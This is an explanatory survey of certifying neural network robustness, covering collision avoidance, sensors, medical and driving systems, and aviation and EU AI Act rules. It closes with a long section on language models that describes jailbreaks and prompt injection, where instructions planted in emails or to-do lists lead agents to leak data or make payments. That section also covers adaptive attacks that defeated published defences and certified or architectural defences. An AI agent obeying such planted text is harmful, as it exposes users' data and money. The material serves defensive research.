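ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is unusually well suited to proof for a safety-critical system. Its inputs are a handful of measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, so engineers can state the right answer for a whole range of situations at once, which they cannot do for systems that take camera images. The rules for aircraft, cars and medical devices have to cover both kinds of system, and most let developers choose between tests and proofs.

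### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft whether and how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers first calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this table takes more than 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 neural networks that imitate the table needs less than 3 MB.

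Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five options, and the system advises the one with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict", meaning no turn, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

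Earlier tests of the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give wrong advice in a situation between the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues therefore built Reluplex, an SMT solver that splits a ReLU into its two cases only when simpler repairs fail. They used it to check ten properties.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
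| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
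| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |
| The advice is consistent in a particular region (three versions) | 1 each | Proved |

The 35 refutations in the second row arose because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. The researchers judged this behaviour acceptable, which means the property was too strict. The other refutation exposed a real disagreement between the network and the table. Simulations had already shown the same fault, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

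Katz and colleagues also tested ordinary robustness at five arbitrary inputs to one network. At three of them, changing each value by up to 0.1 never altered the advice. The other two had adversarial examples within 0.05 but none within 0.025.

These proofs were slow at first. The 41 in the first row took about 110 hours in total. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the fastest tools settled many ACAS Xu tasks in under three seconds, and in 2026 the winning tool solved all of them.

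Much of this success comes from having only five inputs. Halving each input's range creates only 32 regions to check, so a verifier can keep dividing them. The inputs also have physical meanings, so engineers can write properties that require the advice to be correct, not just constant.

Even with these proofs, safety depends on the network receiving accurate inputs. If an attacker feeds the aircraft a false position for the intruder, the network may give correct advice for the wrong situation. Katz and colleagues also acknowledged that rounding errors meant Reluplex could not guarantee soundness. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) addresses this weakness with a version of the verifier Marabou that outputs its proofs. ACAS Xu is one of the few competition benchmarks small enough for this version to handle.

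### Checking every entry in the table

Ten properties leave most of the advice unchecked. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe a design that covers all of it:

1. Train a network to imitate the table.
2. Run the network on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
3. Store the entries that it gets wrong in a second, much smaller table.
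4. In flight, look in the small table first, and use the network only if the situation is not there.

The combined system agrees with the original table on every entry, however inaccurate the network is. A less accurate network only makes the small table larger. Christensen and colleagues tested the design on simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems. Their best networks got at least 97% of the entries right. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for the horizontal version and more than ten times smaller for the vertical version.

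This amounts to a proof by exhaustive checking, which is possible only because there are few inputs and a table of correct answers exists. The proof covers only the grid of situations in the table, so a system that does not round its readings to the grid has no guarantee between grid points. An earlier version of the design used verifiers on 304,000 continuous boxes to cover the points in between, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to loss of separation. The full ACAS X tables are also up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones.

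### A fuel-injection sensor

A proof can be useful even without an attacker. In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) trained a network that uses readings from two real sensors to estimate how much fuel enters an engine. They wanted a specification, meaning a provable limit on the estimate's error when the readings are slightly wrong, although they did not expect anyone to attack the network.

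Based on the noise they had observed, they allowed errors of up to 1% in each reading from one sensor and 0.1% in the reading from the other. They then adapted Wong and Kolter's certified training to a network that outputs a quantity instead of a label. The verifier finds a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the estimate. If the true quantity is y, the squared error cannot exceed

max((l − y)², (u − y)²),

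and training makes this bound small. The network had to fit in an engine controller, so it had only 32 hidden neurons. That also made exact verification practical, at 15 to 20 minutes for all 1,000 test cases. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true quantity.

| Training | No noise | Random noise | PGD attack | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% |
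| With random noise added | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% |
| Certified | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% |

Certified training cut the worst-case error by almost two-thirds, but the certified network was less accurate than the other two under random noise. It is the better choice only if the engine must tolerate the worst combination of sensor errors, which random noise will rarely produce.

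The figures are also averages over recorded test cases, and the error limit is much higher for some readings. For the smallest fifth of fuel quantities, the certified network's average worst-case error is 34.52%. Large quantities matter more in practice, so Wong and colleagues trained another network to be robust only in the upper two-fifths of the range. In that part of the range, it had about 3% error without noise and a proven worst case of 10.69%, while a network with ordinary training had 2.7% error without noise and a proven worst case of 17.78%.

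### Medical images

In 2023 Laousy and colleagues also obtained certified results for medical images. They applied randomised smoothing, with a diffusion model as the denoiser, to networks that outline regions in chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and colonoscopy images. These networks label every pixel, so the method certifies pixels individually. The researchers then measured how well the certified region overlapped with the correct outline.

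The certificates cover only small ℓ2 changes, and a different scanner or an unusual patient can change an image by far more.

Medical device regulators have relied on clinical evidence. Valentin notes that in 2018 regulators approved the first device that uses machine learning to make screening decisions on its own. Its maker had tested it in a clinical trial, which measures accuracy on real patients but not resistance to attack.

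### Camera-based driving

A high-definition colour frame contains about 6.2 million numbers, whereas an ACAS Xu network takes five inputs. No table lists the correct answer for each frame, and nobody can define mathematically which frames show a pedestrian. Attackers can alter the image with stickers, projected light or printed patterns, and rain or dirt can alter it too. Even for small traffic-sign classifiers, the winning tool in the 2026 competition run by Ladner and colleagues produced no proofs of robustness.

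Car makers therefore rely on tests and on safeguards outside the network. Valentin describes *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 2019 report by eleven automotive companies that sets out twelve principles. These include defining the conditions in which the car may drive itself, letting the car hand control back to the driver, and recording data. The report also raises concerns about deep learning, including the choice of training data, uncertain predictions and how performance is measured.

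Road tests can show that a car is safe on average, but they take a long time and provide little evidence about its safety under attack. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the rule of three (three divided by the failure rate), a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is no higher.

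Researchers have also used experiments to evaluate camera-based landing. Valentin cites a 2022 report, published by the US Federal Aviation Administration, that tested a neural network's position estimates and their uncertainty in a system that guides small aircraft to the runway with one camera.

### Aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published some of the most detailed guidance on neural networks in aircraft. Its 2024 concept paper calls for "learning assurance", evidence that the data, training and resulting network will make the system perform as intended. According to Christensen and colleagues, developers must support this with limits on how much worse the network may do on new inputs, and with evidence that it stays stable and robust in all its intended operating conditions, including rare ones.

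EASA also wants the system to monitor during operation whether its inputs lie within the range and distribution for which its performance holds, whether its outputs stay within set limits, and how confident it is. These checks may detect a camera covered in snow, but an attacker might evade them, as attackers have evaded many detectors.

EASA accepts proofs but does not require them. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 study by EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, found that formal methods (techniques for mathematical proof) could help to meet several certification objectives, including those on stability and robustness. The study tested these methods on a network that predicts when mechanical bearings will wear out, so that ground crews can plan maintenance. It recommended no particular method and concluded that the tools still needed to scale better. *Formulating a Learning Assurance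 Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) confirms that EASA sets objectives but provides no regulatory guidelines on the tools for meeting them.

Christensen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether EASA requires completely correct outputs over the whole grid. They present this as a requirement in their abstract, but in their introduction they describe the built-in protection of their design as "exceeding EASA's requirements". The introduction fits EASA's own publications better. But Christensen and colleagues also read the guidance as ruling out reliance on statistical testing alone.

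The concept paper is guidance, although EASA has already used special conditions to apply its first two concept papers to individual certification projects. EASA is still developing general rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public comment period ended in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the evidence required will depend on how much authority the AI has and how it affects safety.

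EASA is extending its guidance to systems that may operate without a person present, which makes it more pressing to decide whether robustness must be proved. Its draft of the next concept paper (EASA, 2026) covers this "advanced automation", with comments due by August 2026.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for machine learning in aviation. Christensen and colleagues, who call it AS6983, still described it as "forthcoming" in August 2026, so it does not yet require anything. They describe an earlier certification argument for ACAS Xu that used both formal verification and performance measurements to meet the draft's objectives. The draft therefore appears to allow proofs as one kind of evidence.

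Existing methods may be enough for less critical functions. Aviation standards grade software from level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to level A, where it could be catastrophic. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have fitted some machine-learning systems into the usual process up to level C, including one that reads runway signs. Levels A and B need further methods designed for AI.

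### Standards and guidance in other fields

Outside aviation, the main documents also stop short of requiring a proof.

| Document | What it asks for or describes | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021), on the robustness of neural networks | Surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness | Accepted as one method |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | Explains how to choose and apply formal methods to prove robustness | The subject of the standard, but not an obligation to use one |
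| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles | Asks for safety requirements, suitable data, testing and an argument that the system is safe | Not required |
| US Food and Drug Administration draft guidance on AI in medical devices (January 2025) | Asks for validation of performance and lists altered inputs among the security risks | Not mentioned |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences | Describes adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as defences | Described as an option |

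ISO/IEC 24029-2 comes closest to a standard for robustness certificates. It helps a developer who has already decided to prove a property, but a regulator or customer would have to decide which property and perturbation budget matter for a particular product. The NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary and sets no pass mark for any defence.

ISO/PAS 8800 suits driving better than a fixed robustness test would. It builds on existing car-safety standards that cover faults and functions that fall short even when nothing is broken. A developer can combine road tests, simulations and backup systems in one safety argument, and could include a proof about a small component such as a controller. Its weakness is that an assessor has to judge whether the attacks in the tests were strong enough.

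### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Its fifth paragraph requires developers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the article concerns how a deployed system behaves when someone deliberately interferes with it, not theft of the model.

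The Act does not mention mathematical proofs of robustness, and under its wording, heuristic defences such as detectors and adversarial training could count as measures against attack. The law also became slightly less strict as legislators revised it. A draft quoted in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) required high-risk systems to be "resilient" to errors and faults, whereas the final text requires them to be "as resilient as possible".

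The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, but it is hard to say what counts as appropriate. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the Act's robustness requirements are too vague and need standards suited to each context. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes that developers present a structured argument linking each robustness claim to evidence. The Act also requires developers to tell users about a system's robustness and its limits, so they might have to publish a figure such as accuracy under attack.

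Such figures depend heavily on the choice of test. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents software that runs more than 50 attacks and maps the results to the Act's requirements. On leading CIFAR-10 models, accuracy averaged over several types of attack was 23.5 percentage points higher than under the worst type. A developer who reported only the average could make a vulnerable system look compliant.

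These duties will apply later than legislators first planned. EU governments have given final approval to an amendment that postpones them (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, June 2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates. Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for high-risk AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

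Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, because the Act leaves it to their regulators to write its requirements into their own rules. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. Aviation regulators will therefore decide whether tests are enough for the landing aid and ACAS Xu. They could require a proof for a network with five inputs long before they could reasonably require one for a network that processes camera images.

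## Language models and agents

An image classifier chooses one label from a fixed list. A language model reads text of any length and writes text in reply. An agent is a language model that can also act on what it reads, using tools such as an email account or a payment system. The certificates for images do not transfer well to language models and agents, because they require a measure of distance between inputs and a label that should stay the same for nearby inputs.

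Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the distance between two texts. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence's wording but reverses its meaning, and a paraphrase can keep the meaning even if every word is different. Attackers also have little reason to keep their changes small. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023) points out that someone who wants forbidden instructions from a chatbot doesn't need to hide the altered request from anybody. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) notes that researchers therefore almost always let the attacker submit any text.

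A request also has many acceptable answers, and whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but it may count a harmless answer as a successful attack or fail under the same attack as the model under test. A defence that used the same judge as its filter would get a perfect score by definition. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences under these conditions. They also mention the more optimistic view that jailbreaks may be an easier problem than adversarial images because the system only has to prevent one kind of behaviour.

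### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent, such as explaining how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model reads while working for the user, such as an email or web page, and the model follows them. The attacker may want an agent to send out private data, delete a file or make a payment.

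*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's text. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of words, with no grammar to separate them, and neither prompting nor training has reliably made models keep them apart.

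### The twelve-defence study

*The Attacker Moves Second*, released in October 2025, tested published defences against both kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose twelve defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences relied on special prompts, training against known attacks, separate detectors, or secret checks that the attacker supposedly could not anticipate.

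The automated attacks all repeatedly proposed inputs, scored the defended system's responses and revised the most promising attempts. In some tests, the attacker was a language model trained on its scores with reinforcement learning. In others, a language model rewrote the best earlier attempts, and one test also used gradients.

The table gives results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office and travel tasks while reading planted instructions. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

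| Defence | Method | User tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Adaptive attack on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
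| Model Armor | Detector | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The other five defences did no better. Attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against four of them, and every attempt to redirect the model got past the fifth, Data Sentinel. Three of the five trained the model on attacks prepared in advance. Adversarial training for images works better because it computes new attacks against the current network at every training step.

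The success rates on GPT-5 Mini are lower, but the fixed attack never succeeded on that model, even without a defence. Nasr and colleagues stopped each search after 800 queries and believe more queries would raise these rates. PIGuard protected both models better than the other detectors did, but Gemini completed only about half as many tasks with it.

The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an agent to read, watched what it did and tried again. They did not know which defence, if any, they faced, but together they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that people and the automated search both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, the best single participant in 75% and the participants together in 100%. Comparing the search with all the participants together favours people, because hundreds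 of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once.

A defence that someone eventually beats may still make successful attacks rarer. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the success rate of contest entries from 11.1% to 0.4%, but on one version of GPT-5 the rate rose slightly.

### Newer tests

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including several newer ones, against a weaker attacker who does not know the defence and sees only whether an attack succeeded. The attacker uses a language model to rewrite the planted text over six rounds. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack success rate from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, a newer filter. The success rate with no defence was 52.4%. *Claudini* reported that AI agents can also devise stronger attack algorithms themselves.

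Filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". An attacker can write the harmful step as an ordinary list item, which doesn't look like an injected instruction. On such tasks, attacks succeeded against PIGuard 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything.

Some models now resist most single attempts without a separate defence, but repeated attempts still often succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, while it was writing code. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred, so some targets were much harder to attack than others.

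### Erase-and-check

A filter can come with a proof if the threat model limits how much text the attacker may add. Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, starts with an ordinary filter that labels prompts as safe or harmful. Suppose the attacker can add up to d tokens (words or word fragments) to the end of a harmful prompt. The method works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
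2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, continuing until d tokens are gone.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

If the attacker added d tokens or fewer, one of the versions is exactly the original prompt P. So if the filter flags P, erase-and-check flags P with any permitted addition α. Over a set of harmful prompts, this gives

share of P + α flagged ≥ share of P flagged, for every α of at most d tokens.

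A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ additions of 20 tokens, but undoing any of them takes only 21 checks. The guarantee equals the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, so measuring it requires no attacks. Kumar and colleagues measured an accuracy of 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test prompts with DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the task. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the DistilBERT filter misses fewer than 2.5% of similar prompts.

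False alarms make erase-and-check less useful, because a safe prompt passes only if the filter accepts every version of it. When set to handle additions of up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, the method passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. A 30-token prompt needs 21 checks if the attacker can add up to 20 tokens only at the end, about 400 if that block can go anywhere, and about 770,000 if the attacker can scatter six tokens through the prompt. With DistilBERT, checking a prompt took an average of 0.3 seconds for a block and 28 seconds for six scattered tokens. Checking a random 30% of the versions of the prompt was much faster and caught over 90% of attacks that added text to the end, but it provides no guarantee.

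Twenty tokens is only about 80 characters, and the proof does not cover attacks that reword the request. Many successful attacks in the twelve-defence study reworded the request or added several sentences. The proof is also one-sided, because added text could still make a safe prompt look harmful. Kumar and colleagues see little reason for users to do this to their own prompts, but someone who controls an email could add such text to stop an assistant from reading the message.

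### Smoothing for text

Randomised smoothing needs a different kind of noise for text because Gaussian noise cannot be added to words. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) removes random tokens from the prompt but leaves the developer's fixed instructions intact.

A simple version shows how removal can give a certificate. Suppose a filter judges many copies of a 100-token prompt, each reduced to 10 random tokens, and the majority decides. If an attacker replaces five tokens, the chance that a copy contains none of them is

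(90 · 89 · 88 · 87 · 86) / (100 · 99 · 98 · 97 · 96) ≈ 0.58.

The attack can therefore affect at most 42% of the copies, so a verdict that holds for more than 92% of them before the attack keeps its majority. But the filter receives only a tenth of each prompt, which is often too little to tell what the user wants.

SmoothLLM, an earlier method, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because the success of real attacks declines gradually as more characters change. The paper instead assumes that an attack with at least k changed characters fails with probability at least 1 − ε, and uses two known attack methods to estimate how success declines. This assumption is more realistic, but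 the resulting certificate gives little assurance against a new attack that survives the changes better.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general and adds a step that rectifies the disrupted prompt to preserve more of the model's helpfulness.

### Vassilev's impossibility proof

These certificates cover only a small part of what an attacker could write. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no defence can cover all of it. The article appeared in a journal in May 2026, and NIST, Vassilev's employer, announced it as proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

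The proof assumes that prompts can have any length and that the policy forbids infinitely many of them, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. It represents the guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

1. Pick a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
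2. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some x, and then outputs x.
3. The program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number for everything else. If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n.
4. If the program ever stopped, it would output a prompt that no program this short can output. It therefore never stops, so the checker accepts no proof of any of these true statements.

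Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow, because the unprovable statements concern the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without finding the shortest program that outputs it. Vassilev also defines the forbidden prompts in the proof as ones that the policy blocks. A filter that rejects every prompt is a counterexample. It has one rule and no prompt gets past it, yet the theorem about program lengths still applies.

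A second version of the theorem covers real models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. It assumes that the policy has far fewer rules than there are adversarial prompts, but one rule can block any number of prompts. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, a perfect filter could in principle list every forbidden one, although the list would be far too long to write.

The practical conclusion may still be right for a general-purpose chatbot that has to stay useful, although the record of broken defences is better evidence for it. Even then, it would rule out only a guarantee that covers every prompt. Erase-and-check's guarantee covers a limited set of inputs, and a system that accepts only a short menu of commands can be checked completely. A developer can also limit what an agent can do, so the system doesn't need to recognise every malicious prompt. NIST itself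 advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds.

### Agents that restrict what untrusted text can cause

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and others, limits the damage by separating planning from reading:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program that lists the tool calls to make.
2. A second model, which cannot use tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address.
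3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels against a security policy before each tool call.

If the software works correctly, planted text cannot add a tool call that the program does not contain, but it can still corrupt a value. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a bill, an attacker who controls the bill can insert a different account number, and only a suitable policy would stop the payment. The labels also fail if someone tricks the user into pasting malicious text into the request, because CaMeL treats the request as trusted.

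According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. CaMeL's designers showed that information can still leak through side channels, which are indirect signals such as the agent's observable behaviour. In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

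Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their study because attacks against these designs were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that the designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

Progent, a less restrictive design, checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it lowered task completion by at most 7 points, and their attack succeeded against it 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent cut attack success on a small open model from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tried only one attack template, so this is weak evidence. Progent checks the rules exactly, but an attack can still succeed if the rules permit too much.

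*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a more precise guarantee, with proofs checked by the program Isabelle/HOL. It compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and safeguards, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if an injection lets an attacker learn nothing about the user's data that the reference agent would not also reveal. For example, suppose a user authorises an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that obtains the calendar reveals nothing extra, since a genuine request would have worked too, but one that obtains a password reset code reveals data that the reference agent would have kept private.

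Dongol's "fence theorem" covers agents that permanently lose every tool an injection could call as soon as they first read untrusted text. Every plan is then relatively secure under these conditions:

- Each injection causes a single tool call.
- The times at which the model obeys injections are fixed in advance and do not depend on secrets or on the safeguards' responses.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the messages it receives, but learns nothing from their timing or number.
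- The run is finite, although a further assumption extends the result to endless runs.

The restriction on an agent's tools has to take effect before the agent reads any untrusted text. If the agent reads an email and then a secret while it still has its sending tool, an injection in the email can make it send the secret.

However, the agent cannot use those tools afterwards, so it could summarise an email but not reply to it. Dongol does not measure how many tasks this prevents, and notes that an agent forbidden to do anything would also count as relatively secure. Asking the user to approve the exact text of each reply keeps the sending tool available, but an attacker who can time the replies may then learn whether a secret matches the approved text.

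The theorem covers only leaks, not an injection that deletes a file without revealing anything. It also excludes agents whose model chooses every tool call as it goes, because they have no fixed plan to compare with. An agent asked to do everything on a to-do list cannot make a complete plan until it has read the list. On many such tasks, Progent permits only tools that read information, which keeps attackers from changing anything but also prevents the agent from doing the work.
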